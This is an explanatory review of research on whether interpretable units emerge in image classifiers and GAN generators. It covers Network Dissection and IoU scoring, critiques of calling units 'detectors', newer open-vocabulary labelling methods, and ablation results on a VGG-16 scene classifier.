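# Whether interpretable units emerge in deep networks during training, in classifiers and in generators

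## What it means for a unit in a network to be interpretable

Researchers call a unit in a deep neural network interpretable when its activity tracks something people have a word for, such as trees, doors or airplanes. Units are the thousands of small elements that turn the network's input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Training sets the numbers used in those calculations by repeated small corrections. Designers choose how many units a network has and how they connect, but not what each unit responds to. Even so, researchers have repeatedly found interpretable units in trained networks.

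*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation of interpretable units back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn neurons that encode interpretable features. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and the deeper ones to more complex patterns. Soon afterwards Karpathy and others found neurons in text networks that keep track of quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Researchers did most of this work by hand, one neuron at a time, and a few striking examples cannot show how common interpretable neurons are.

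### Layers, units and activation maps

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In a fully connected layer, each unit produces one number per input. Image networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, where each unit applies the same small set of weights at every position of the previous layer's output. This produces a grid of numbers, called the unit's activation map, with high values where the pattern the unit responds to occurs. Engineers often call a convolutional unit a channel or a filter, and a unit that produces a single number a neuron. "Unit" covers both, including the neurons of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

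Deeper units respond to larger patches of an image. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) measured this by covering small squares of an image, one at a time, and recording how much each unit's activity changed. In the paper's scene classifier, a convolutional neural network (CNN), the patch that affected a unit grew from about 18 pixels across at the first stage to about 72 at the last convolutional stage. A unit that responds to a patch 18 pixels across can detect little more than an edge or a colour, but a patch 72 pixels across is large enough to contain an object such as a lamp.

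### A classifier and a generator

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The network was trained on Places365, a collection of 1.8 million photographs, each with one of 365 scene labels such as "ski resort" or "bedroom". The last convolutional layer has 512 units, and each produces an activation map of 14 by 14 values. The high values in unit 150's map lie over airplanes. The scene labels include "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane", and not every picture of a runway has an airplane in it.

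A generator turns random numbers into an image. The usual example in this literature is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which the generator trains against a second network that learns to tell its images from real photographs. Bau and colleagues studied a Progressive GAN trained on 2.2 million photographs of kitchens. This design produces fairly large and realistic pictures. Its fifteen convolutional layers turn a vector of 512 random numbers into a 256-by-256-pixel picture of a kitchen, working on grids that start at 4 by 4 and grow. As in classifiers, single units match things in the picture. Unit 381, for instance, is active where lamp shades appear.

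A unit in a classifier that matches a concept is a concept detector, but a matching unit in a generator is better called a concept unit, because it becomes active before there is an image in which to detect anything. The activity of unit 381, for example, is part of the computation that will draw a lamp shade. This difference affects what researchers can test. With a classifier, they compare a unit's activation map with the input image and check whether switching the unit off changes the label. With a generator, they compare the map with the output image, and switching the unit off may remove the object from the picture.

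### Matching a concept

Each layer of a generator must contain information about the objects in the picture, such as lamp shades, because the later layers draw the picture from that layer's activity alone. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) make this point in *GAN Dissection* and ask how the layer encodes the information, for example whether drawing a tree depends mainly on a few units and hardly at all on the others. Showing that a layer contains information is a weak finding for classifiers too. Even in networks with random weights, a linear formula fitted to a layer's activity can recover a broad range of properties of the input, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

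In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) define interpretability as the degree to which single units align with concepts that people understand. They score alignment by how much the region where a unit is most active overlaps the region that the concept covers. A fully interpretable layer would resemble a one-hot code, in which each variable matches exactly one concept. They did not expect real networks to come close to this, because earlier work had often found that a concept aligned with a combination of several units.

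On this definition, whether a unit counts as interpretable depends on the list of concepts it is tested against. A concept here is a category that people can name and label in data, such as an object, a part, a material, a texture or a colour. A unit that responds to something coherent but missing from the list scores badly, so any count of interpretable units includes only those that match the available labels. Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, for any distinct and reusable piece of information, and they allow that a network may represent concepts for which people have no words.

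A match between a unit's activity and a concept also doesn't show that the unit affects the network's output. Barez and colleagues require evidence of both in their example of a neuron for "blue" in a language model. The neuron's activity should be high at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and forcing it to other values should shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. The dissection studies test these separately, measuring the match before they intervene. That order seems safer because, as Shi and colleagues warn, a network may not use a feature even when a verbal description fits it well.

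### What "emerge" claims

A tree unit is said to have emerged if nothing in the training signal labelled trees. How surprising this is depends on what the signal did contain. Zhou and colleagues trained their 2014 network on 2.4 million photographs with 205 scene labels. A label such as "bedroom" applied to the whole picture, and nothing marked the bed. Scenes were a good test case because the objects in them are obvious candidates for what the inner units should represent. A bedroom, for example, more or less consists of a bed, a lamp, a side table and some walls. It is harder to say in advance what the units should represent in a network that learns to recognise objects. The mouth, eyes and nose have names because of what they do, but the parts of a face that help most in recognising it may be different ones.

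Scene labels give a network indirect information about objects. Bau and colleagues raised the possibility in 2020 that a taxonomy of several hundred scenes might encode just the distinctions a network needs to learn about objects. Generators mostly avoid this problem because they are trained without labels, although someone did sort the photographs so that one generator was trained only on kitchens and another only on churches. The church generator still has units that match trees, as the scene classifier does.

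Emergence also implies that training made the units interpretable, so testing for it requires a comparison with an untrained network. Zhou and colleagues included one in 2017, a copy of the image classifier AlexNet with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that trained and random networks could not be told apart by automated scoring methods, which have a language model describe a feature in words and then check the description. Those scores differ from the overlap measure for image units, so the result does not overturn the dissection findings. It does mean that a high interpretability score is poor evidence of emergence without an untrained network for comparison.

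### Two senses of "disentangled"

Researchers often call interpretable units disentangled. The word causes trouble, because a neighbouring literature uses it for something else.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, set the goal of representations that "disentangle the factors of variation" in data. For example, an image results from the interaction of light sources, object shapes and surface materials, and a good representation would separate these. Later work pursued this goal mostly for latent variables, the input or code variables of a generative model. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) gives an informal definition, in which a change in one factor of variation, such as an object's position, should change only one variable of the representation. It adds that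 no formal definition was widely accepted. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) points out that even the informal definition leaves unclear whether one factor may spread over several variables if each variable stands for a single factor. The original wording seems to allow this, while the common metrics are based on the assumption that it does not happen.

Hidden units that match concepts differ from latent variables that capture factors of variation. Factors of variation are supposed to be few and independent, and they usually describe the whole image. Concepts such as "oven" and "chair" are numerous, each is absent from most images, and they tend to appear together. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) makes a similar distinction: latent variables learned without supervision should capture the main independent factors, which need not align with human categories, whereas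 the concepts people perceive are often not independent.

The dissection studies blur the distinction between disentangled variables and interpretable units. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a disentangled representation aligns its variables with a meaningful factorisation of the problem, or with units that have a meaning, such as a face or a wheel. In 2020 Bau and colleagues called training better disentangled models an open problem. Their examples of efforts to solve it included InfoGAN and beta-VAE, which work on latent variables, and a method for making a classifier's hidden units interpretable.

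Evidence for disentanglement in one of these senses is not evidence for it in the other. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw one blurred spot at a given position. The network received the x and y coordinates through separate inputs, so the latent variables were disentangled by construction. During training it saw every value of x and every value of y, but no combination that put the spot in a central region of the image. When asked for a spot in that region, it drew several at once, apparently by overlaying images it had memorised. Layer-by-layer measurements showed that x and y became less separate with depth. This was a toy task, and the measurements concerned whole layers rather than the match between single units and concepts, but it shows that disentangled inputs can become entangled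 in a network's hidden layers.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues found almost no units that corresponded to objects in the first convolutional layer of a Progressive GAN, one step away from the random vector. The exceptions were two units that tended to match the ceiling of the room. They found many object units in layers 4 to 7. They did not test the random vector itself, but there is little reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything. The latent space of a generative model often has no preferred axes unless somebody imposes them, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

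### Units with several meanings

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated to a human observer. Shi and colleagues describe neurons in the early layers of language models that each respond to one compound word and also to unrelated word sequences.

Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic units. The activity of a layer with 512 units is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of that space (together the axes form the natural basis), but a feature of the input may correspond to any direction. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which works tolerably well as long as each feature is rare. Polysemantic units do not prove the hypothesis, however. Shi and colleagues note that they also appear when features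 are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the axes, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) adds that they can arise incidentally.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train afterwards on the recorded activity of one layer. It rebuilds that activity from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept, but they need to check this in each case. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

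Polysemantic units are the main reason much of the field has turned from single units to other directions in a layer's activity, as Barez and colleagues recount. But researchers still study single units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons of language models give as sparse a description of the computation as sparse autoencoders do, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

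The questions that the dissection studies raised therefore remain open. Do many units match a single concept, or only the few chosen as illustrations? Does the network use these units, or do they merely accompany the computation that matters? Does it make a difference whether the network is trained with labels, without labels, or to generate images? Can a designer get more such units by changing how the network is trained?

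## How a unit is matched to a concept

To learn how common interpretable units are, researchers need a test they can run on every unit of a network without a person studying each one. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced such a test for convolutional networks. The test treats each unit as a detector that marks out one kind of thing in photographs, a task called segmentation, and scores the unit at this task for each of more than a thousand concepts.

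### The labelled images

The test requires photographs already marked to show where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden, which has labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. In their longer account of the method, Zhou and colleagues give a total of 1,197 classes, but the six figures above add up to 1,376, so some words probably count in more than one category.

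Most labels apply to single pixels, but scene and texture labels cover whole images. A program assigned the colour names automatically. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers merged synonyms, ignored distinctions of position such as "left", and left out any label with fewer than ten sample images. A colour has 59,250 sample images on average and a scene only 38, so the scores for scenes are based on much less evidence.

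### From activation map to score

For each unit, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map. The network needs no further training.
2. Find the unit's threshold, the value that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbours.
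4. Mark as active every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. Compare the active pixels with the pixels that have a given label, and repeat this for every label.

The comparison in the last step uses intersection over union, or IoU. For a unit k and a concept c,

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where M_k(x) is the set of active pixels in image x, L_c(x) is the set of pixels labelled c, and the bars count pixels. The top line counts pixels that are in both sets, and the bottom line counts pixels that are in at least one. If the two regions coincide in every image the IoU is 1, and if they never meet it is 0. The sums run only over images with at least one label of the same category as c, because the merged collections do not all have every type of label.

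Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the best match. They rate a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches, so ten units that detect dogs add one to the count. Other thresholds gave different counts, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same.

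### A segmentation network in place of human labels

Human labels limit the test to photographs that somebody has annotated, so it cannot be applied to generators, which produce new pictures. Later studies therefore used a segmentation network, a separate program trained on human labels to mark objects, parts and materials in any picture.

In 2020 Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network to score units against 1,825 concepts. They also raised the share of positions counted as active from 0.5% to 1%. The longer concept list has no scenes or textures, and most of its entries are halves of objects, because the researchers divided each of 335 object classes into a top, bottom, left and right half. The segmentation network also makes mistakes. Its average IoU is 54.2% for materials, but only 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. Random errors would lower a good unit's score, but if the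 same background misleads both the unit and the segmentation network, the score could be too high.

In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept. They picked the threshold t that maximises

I(active above t; concept present) / H(active above t, concept present)

The numerator, I, is mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the unit is active at a pixel reduces the uncertainty about whether the concept is present there. The denominator, H, is joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the two together. The ratio is 0 when unit and concept are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The researchers chose the threshold on a separate set of images and set the cut-off for a match at an IoU of 0.05.

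A threshold chosen this way can raise scores, because the active region can grow or shrink to fit the concept. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. These scores are not comparable with those from a fixed threshold, which Bau and colleagues used for both generators and classifiers in 2020.

A segmentation network trained on real photographs can fail on a generator's distorted pictures. In an older bedroom generator, Bau and colleagues found units that seemed to match "sky", "ground" and "building". When they excluded units whose most activating pictures looked least like real photographs, most of these matches disappeared.

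### What an IoU of 0.04 amounts to

Suppose a concept covers 5% of all pixels and a unit is active on 0.5% of them. If the unit were unrelated to the concept, 5% of its active area would still fall on the concept by chance, and the IoU would be about 0.005. The highest possible IoU is 0.005 / 0.05, or 0.10, when all of the unit's active area falls on the concept, because the unit is active on too few pixels to cover the whole concept.

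At the cut-off of 0.04, about 42% of the unit's active area lies on the concept. This is more than eight times the share expected by chance, so the association is real. But most of the active area lies elsewhere, and the unit covers only about 4% of the concept's pixels, so the word "detector" overstates how well it picks out the concept.

The same arithmetic gives different results for other sizes of concept and other thresholds:

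| Pixels where the unit is active | Pixels with the concept | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Share of active area on the concept at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.003 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 0.5% | 12.5% | 0.005 | 0.04 | 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.008 | 0.20 | 23% |

These figures assume that the unit is active on the stated share of the scored pixels, which will be only roughly true in practice. Even so, a single cut-off sets very different standards for concepts of different sizes. For a small concept, a unit can pass with 8% of its active area on the concept. A concept that fills more than an eighth of the pixels can hardly have a detector at all under the 2017 settings. The test also became easier to pass between 2017 and 2020, because the active share rose from 0.5% to 1% while the cut-off stayed at 0.04.

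A fixed threshold also favours labels for small things. For example, a unit's active area might always lie on dogs, with 60% of it on their heads. If dogs cover 5% of the pixels and dog heads 1%, the IoU is 0.10 for "dog" and 0.25 for "dog head", so the unit gets the narrower label.

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben objects in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that even the best example units in the 2017 study had an IoU of about 30%, which he reads as a match of only 30%. But low scores are partly a product of the activation threshold, because a unit active on 0.5% of pixels cannot reach 30% for any concept that covers more than about 1.7% of them. His complaint that nobody explained the 0.04 cut-off is harder to answer. A stable ranking of networks under other cut-offs supports comparisons between them, but it does not justify calling any particular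 unit a detector.

### Whether people agree with the labels

Zhou and colleagues compared Network Dissection's automatic labels with human ones in the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes. People first wrote a short description of each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most. Other people then accepted or rejected these descriptions, and the units with accepted descriptions counted as interpretable. In the main test, raters saw fifteen images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a given word or phrase described most of those regions. They did not know whether the phrase came from a person or from Network Dissection.

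| Layer | Interpretable units | Human label accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Automatic labels came closest to human ones in the last layer, conv5, where units tend to match objects. For object units in that layer, raters accepted 75% of automatic labels and 90% of human labels. For texture units, they accepted 39% and 96%. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures suited only a minority of the units in that layer. Some disagreements concern wording more than substance. For example, a person described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines" and the algorithm labelled it "crosswalk".

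For generators, Bau and colleagues collected 3,728 human labels for the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator. Each worker described a unit's highlighted patches in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the labels were the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The automatic method gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 0.05, and raters judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate. In 104 cases the label was the same word people had used, and most of the others were close in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa".

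Not all five labels that raters rejected were clear errors by the algorithm. Raters saw only the twenty images that activated a unit most, while the algorithm used a thousand. One unit was mostly active on sofas in its top images but mostly on ceilings in the larger sample. In such a case, the automatic label arguably describes the unit better than the human one.

Both checks have two limits. First, they cover only units that people had already found interpretable. The 71% at conv5 therefore refers to 194 units rather than 256, and the checks cannot show how often the method labels a unit that makes no sense to people. Second, the raters saw only the images that activated each unit most, so they could judge whether a label fitted those images but not whether the unit failed to respond to most other examples of the concept.

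### Missing concepts and shared concepts

In the living-room generator, 47 of the 201 units that people could name received no confident automatic label. One of them became active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, a clear concept for which the segmentation network had no label. Bau and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in Broden and proposed to enlarge it. Adding concepts helps, but people still have to think of them in advance.

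The test also misses concepts that a network spreads over several units, because it compares one unit with one concept at a time. Bau and colleagues accept this but say they set out to measure how closely single units align with concepts, not how much information a layer contains. Two equally accurate networks can score very differently. A low count is therefore no evidence that a network lacks the concept.

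Many units often match the same concept. Bau and colleagues found 65 sofa units among 512 in one layer of the living-room generator, and Freiesleben notes that up to 37 units match "airplane" in ResNet, a much deeper classifier than AlexNet. He takes this as evidence against the idea that each concept has its own unit. Units that match the same concept need not be duplicates. Zhou and colleagues found that detectors for the same object, even within one network, matched different kinds of appearance. The count of unique detectors does not show how many units match each concept.

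Keeping one label per unit leaves out cases where a unit responds to several concepts. Zhou and colleagues show one unit in the classifier GoogLeNet that is active on both horses and dogs, and another that is active on both jets and white ellipsoids. The first might represent a broader concept such as four-legged animals. The second seems more likely to be responding to shape and colour, so a label such as "airplane" would misrepresent it.

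### How selective the "detectors" are

The most direct challenge to the word "detector" came from psychologists who applied the standards of signal detection, the study of how well a signal separates one thing from everything else. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures of selectivity on the same units of an AlexNet trained to recognise objects. It used the units' responses to about 720,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

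One unit in the first fully connected layer scores very differently on different measures. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 98% showed Monarch butterflies. The 2014 study of scene classifiers called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top images shared a concept, so this unit qualifies. But those top images included only 59 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. When the activation threshold was low enough to include most of the Monarch photographs, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else.

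Another common measure compares a unit's mean response to a class, μ_A, with its mean response to everything else, μ_¬A, using the formula (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A). In Gale and colleagues' study, the hidden unit with the highest value scored 0.94, which is close to perfect selectivity, but only 11% of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to the class. They found no hidden unit that responded more to every member of a class than to any other image. In the best unit, 8% of the class's images drew a stronger response than every image outside the class.

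Gale and colleagues retested units that others had labelled as bus detectors using Network Dissection. Their test set had 300 buses among 100,000 photographs. In a VGG-16 trained on scenes, the two best units each had an IoU of 0.15, and buses made up 45 and 53 of the 100 images that activated them most strongly. In a GoogLeNet trained on objects, the unit with the highest IoU for buses, 0.11, had no buses among its top 100 images, while a unit with an IoU of 0.08 had 58. A higher IoU therefore did not guarantee that a unit responded most strongly to buses.

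These results are strong evidence against calling the units detectors, but they do not show that the labels are arbitrary. Buses appear in 0.3% of the photographs, so a unit with 53 buses in its top 100 images finds them at more than 170 times the base rate. Rarity also explains much of the high number of false alarms. Fewer than two in a thousand of the AlexNet images were of monarchs, so even a small error rate on the rest would produce far more false alarms than hits. Each test image also has only one label, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled as something else would count as a false alarm.

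The airplane unit in the 2020 study supports both verdicts. Its IoU for airplanes was 9.0%. Bau and colleagues found that a simple threshold on its activity separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which gives airplanes and non-airplanes equal weight. But only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If all classes were the same size and the unit had the same error rate for airplanes and non-airplanes, it would flag about 84 other images for every airplane it caught. The unit is clearly sensitive to airplanes, but nobody could use it alone to find them.

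Gale and colleagues concede that the required level of selectivity is a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, a unit should respond to most members of a category and respond to them more often than to anything else. The bus and butterfly units do not meet this standard, and are more accurately described as responding to features that are common in buses or butterflies and less common elsewhere.

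### Whether IoU is the wrong measure

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), a later comparison of measures, partly supports the use of IoU. It gives the example of a unit that is active for pets and is tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit responds only to the dogs and the cat. Those three images alone don't show whether it is a "pet" unit or an "animal" unit, because both words fit. Across all six images, IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.67 for "dog", so the correct label scores highest.

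Oikarinen and colleagues used two checks to test 18 measures of how well a unit matches a concept. In one, they randomly removed half of the concept's labels to make it too narrow. In the other, they added labels to make it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Judging a unit only by the images that activate it most strongly failed, although most human checks of unit labels work that way.

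Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing these checks is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient. The pet unit is also an easy case, because its active images coincide exactly with a concept. When the threshold makes every unit active on 0.5% of pixels, most units cannot coincide with a common concept, however selective they are. Network Dissection's weakness therefore seems to lie more in its fixed threshold and low cut-off than in IoU itself.

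Freiesleben raises a different difficulty, that no measure of overlap can show whether a unit affects the network's output. Like Barez and colleagues, he requires evidence of that effect as well as a match, and only an intervention such as switching the unit off can supply it. He also discusses the philosopher Tim Räz, who defends these methods and finds their evidence compelling but, in a view similar to Freiesleben's, still wants researchers to combine several methods.

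### Labels without a fixed list

Since 2022 researchers have mostly tried to label units without relying on a fixed list of concepts. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) traces the main steps. MILAN (2022) trains a captioning model on human descriptions of units so that it can write its own phrases, though these are often too specific. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses a model trained on both images and text to match a unit's responses against a large set of words, without needing labeled pixels. INVERT (2024) allows logical combinations of concepts. Describe-and-Dissect (2025) uses one model to caption the image regions that activate a unit and a language model to condense the captions into a label. MAIA (2024) gives a language model tools to choose, generate and edit images so that it can run small experiments on a unit.

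Similar methods exist for text. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation of a language model's neuron from passages that strongly activated it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes this approach as widely adopted since. To score an explanation, researchers have a language model use it to predict the neuron's activity on other text, then compute the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

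LINE starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model takes these names and their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds of this, the language model also proposes a more general concept that covers the three highest-scoring ones. For one unit, the first guess was "pool table", but pictures of weightlifting activated it more strongly. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that on average 25% of the concepts LINE found were missing from the fixed vocabularies.

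The evidence that the new labels are better is mixed. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on 100 units from each of six networks. They used CoSy, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether generated pictures of the labelled concept activate the unit more than other pictures do. LINE scored 0.95 out of 1 overall and had the best result on every network. But CoSy uses two types of score, and both failed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. Correlation passed those checks, but LINE's average correlations ranged from about 0.03 to 0.08, and Describe-and-Dissect did better on the two networks trained on scenes.

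Such low correlations suggest that even the best available phrase accounts for little of a unit's activity across ordinary images. The model that judged how well each image fitted the label may be partly responsible. LINE also reduces each activation map to a single number per image, so it does not test whether the unit is active where the concept appears in the image. Network Dissection does test this, but researchers who want both open-ended labels and evidence about location still have to combine methods.

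## Object detectors in networks trained to classify scenes

In 2014, three years before Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues counted object units by showing pictures to people. They compared two networks with the AlexNet architecture, one trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene and the other to sort ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The scene network had more object units, which suggests that object labels are not the only reason units come to match objects.

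### How people named the units

Zhou and colleagues first covered small squares of an image to find which part affects each unit. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most from a set of 200,000 and tried the square in about 5,000 positions on each image. They then lined up the resulting maps on the point where the unit was most active and averaged them.

Units responded to a much smaller part of the image than their connections allow. A unit at the last convolutional stage can receive information from a square 195 pixels wide, but the area that affected it was about 72 pixels wide in the scene network and 70 in the object network. This difference is too small to explain why the two networks' units respond to different things.

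Zhou and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name the units. Each worker saw the 60 images that activated a unit most, cropped to the region the unit responded to. The worker typed a word or phrase for what the images had in common, marked any that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. Workers also had to reject three images that clearly did not belong before submitting their answers.

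A unit's precision was the share of its top images that fitted the name workers gave it. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and Zhou and colleagues counted only these. Workers could use any words they liked, so the result did not depend on a fixed list of concepts. But the test covered only each unit's top images. Gale and colleagues later showed that a unit with high precision on these images can still miss most examples of the concept.

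### Scene training and object training

In the early layers of both networks, most of the named units matched simple elements and colours. In the later layers, the scene network had more units for objects and whole scenes, while the object network had more for object parts. At the last convolutional stage of the scene network, 15 units matched buildings, nine matched people and six each matched a different type of lamp. The object network had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs, in line with ImageNet's many animal labels.

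A likely explanation is that hidden units tend to detect the components of whatever the network has to label. Scenes consist of objects, and objects consist of parts. The object network would then need fewer hidden units that detect whole objects, because its output layer already represents them.

Only some objects had units that matched them, and Zhou and colleagues tested two possible reasons. They used 8,220 photographs of the same 205 kinds of scene, in which people had outlined every object. The number of units that matched an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared. They also identified the object that best distinguished each kind of scene from the others. The number of kinds of scene that an object distinguished best correlated at 0.84 with its number of units. Objects that help to tell scenes apart therefore seem more likely to have units than objects that are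 merely common.

Another experiment tested whether the network's labels depended on such objects. Zhou and colleagues took photographs that the network classified correctly and deleted outlined objects one at a time until the label changed, each time choosing the object whose removal least reduced the score for the correct label. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedroom photographs, but a wall remained in only 28% and a window in 21%. A bookcase remained in 96% of the simplified bookstore photographs.

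This experiment shows that beds in the picture affect the label "bedroom", but it does not show that the effect passes through the units that people named. Of the 256 units at the last convolutional stage, 115 did not match any object. Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relied on textures or parts.

### The 2020 study of VGG-16

In 2020 Bau and colleagues applied the automatic method to a VGG-16 trained on 365 scene labels. They counted how many different concepts had at least one unit with an IoU, the measure of overlap, above 0.04:

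| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer (conv5_3) | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| Two layers earlier (conv5_1) | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |

The last layer matched the most object classes, while the number of parts peaked two layers earlier. Both layers have 512 units and the same grid size, so layer width does not explain the rise from 28 to 51 object classes. The difference in parts is too small to mean much in a single network, especially since many of the "parts" were halves of objects.

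Unit 150, the airplane unit, emerged without an airplane label. Its IoU of 9.0% was measured on pictures of places, and its balanced accuracy of 85.6% was measured on ImageNet photographs, which were not used to train the network. The unit can therefore detect airplanes in photographs of single objects as well as in photographs of places. Its response may still depend partly on the surroundings, because many pictures of airliners also show sky or a runway.

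### What happens when the units are removed

Bau and colleagues tested whether the network uses its units by removing some of them and measuring its accuracy again. They removed a unit by setting its output to zero, without retraining the network. For each scene class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy on that class fell when they removed each one alone.

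Each class's accuracy comes from a two-way test between that class and all the others, with equal weight for each side. Chance on this test is 50%. A network that never gave the label "ski resort" would also score 50% on that class, because it would be wrong about every ski resort and right about everything else.

The four most important units for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them had a large effect, and removing the top twenty brought the score close to chance:

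| Units kept in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

The results were similar for the other classes. When Bau and colleagues removed the twenty most important units for a class, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average. When they instead removed the other 492 units, it fell by only 3.6 points on average.

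These drops are probably not an artefact of picking the most damaging units, because Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on separate validation images. The network with only twenty units scored 77.7%, so it was not labelling every image "ski resort", which would have scored 50%.

The twenty units also matter for other classes. Ski resorts are one class in 365, so misclassifying every ski resort image would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so more than half of the drop came from other classes. Some sharing is unavoidable because the layer has only 512 units. With a list of twenty units for each of the 365 classes, the average unit appears on about 14 lists.

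Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detection in this layer is "not spurious". The ablations alone do not establish this, because the researchers chose units by how much damage removing them caused, regardless of which concepts they matched. A network could depend on twenty units for each class even if its units meant nothing to people.

Bau and colleagues also counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. Units important to many classes were more interpretable, with higher IoU scores, than units important to one class or none. This makes sense if concepts such as snow or trees are useful for many scenes. The list of concepts may also contribute to the pattern, because a unit important to only one class may detect something rare that the segmentation network cannot label.

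### An adversarial attack on the units

Bau and colleagues also used the units to study adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for people to notice but make the network mislabel it. They used a method by Carlini and Wagner to alter a picture of a ski resort so that the network labelled it "bedroom". Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where the picture showed no such thing. Across more than 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class or to the false one.

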